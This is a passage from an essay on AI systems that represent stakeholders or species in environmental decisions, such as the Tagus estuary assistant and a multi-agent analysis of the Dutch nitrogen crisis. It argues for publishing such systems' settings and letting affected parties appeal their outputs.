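Michael Saward's account of representation, as Brown describes it, helps to locate such choices. In this account, a *maker* claims to an *audience* that a *subject* stands for an *object*, which is an idea of some real thing, the *referent*. With the Tagus assistant, the researchers were the maker, the assistant was the subject, and the participants were the audience. The referent was the real estuary at Lisbon, with its mud and birds, and the object was an idea of that estuary in which ecological concerns came first.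 Participants dealt only with the assistant, so they could easily forget the researchers and mistake the object for the estuary itself.

A newer system automates even the choice of parties. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (Zeng, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Dutch nitrogen crisis, a long conflict over damage to protected habitats from nitrogen pollution, much of which comes from livestock farming. A user supplies a title, a short description and a time horizon. The software searches for papers and news, identifies the key stakeholders, and creates AI agents to represent them and others to act as experts. The stakeholder agents argue until they reach a decision, and the expert agents analyse its effects. The Dutch analysis produced two possible paths from 2026 to 2041, both of which assumed the public would be reluctant to accept measures against nitrogen.

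That assumption may well be right, but it makes strict protection look less realistic, and it came from the same process that decided who the stakeholders were. If the search did not identify a heath as a stakeholder, no agent would argue for it. The search could also miss a small farmer whom newspapers rarely quote.

Zeng and colleagues note that human experts also have biases, financial interests and political agendas. They respond by making the system auditable, so that people can see which experts it created, how it configured them, what evidence they used and how they reached their conclusions. This is more than most human panels offer. If the builders allowed it, an outsider could also rerun the analysis with one setting changed, as a court could with an AI guardian. But the record covers only the parties that the software included, so it won't reveal any that the software never considered.

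A public body that relies on an AI proxy should therefore publish, before it decides:

- the parties that the system considered, including those it left out and why
- the instructions, weights and floors, and the name of whoever chose each one
- who paid for the system and who can change it
- how far each important setting would have to move before the recommendation changed.

For the marsh, readers would see from the last item that the recommended plan changes when a pair of cranes is valued at $72,000, and again at about $87,000. A minister who had called the recommendation scientific would then have to explain why a pair was worth $90,000 rather than $80,000.

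Publication does little for people who cannot act on it. Anyone the decision affects, and any group willing to speak for a species, should be able to demand that the software be run again with a missing party added or a disputed figure changed. An independent body should hear the appeal and be able to suspend the decision in the meantime. Berlin's Organisms Democracy already lets people bring cases for species without a seat, though only over a small urban forest. The marsh families would also need the documents in their own language and an adviser paid by neither the company nor the software's builder.
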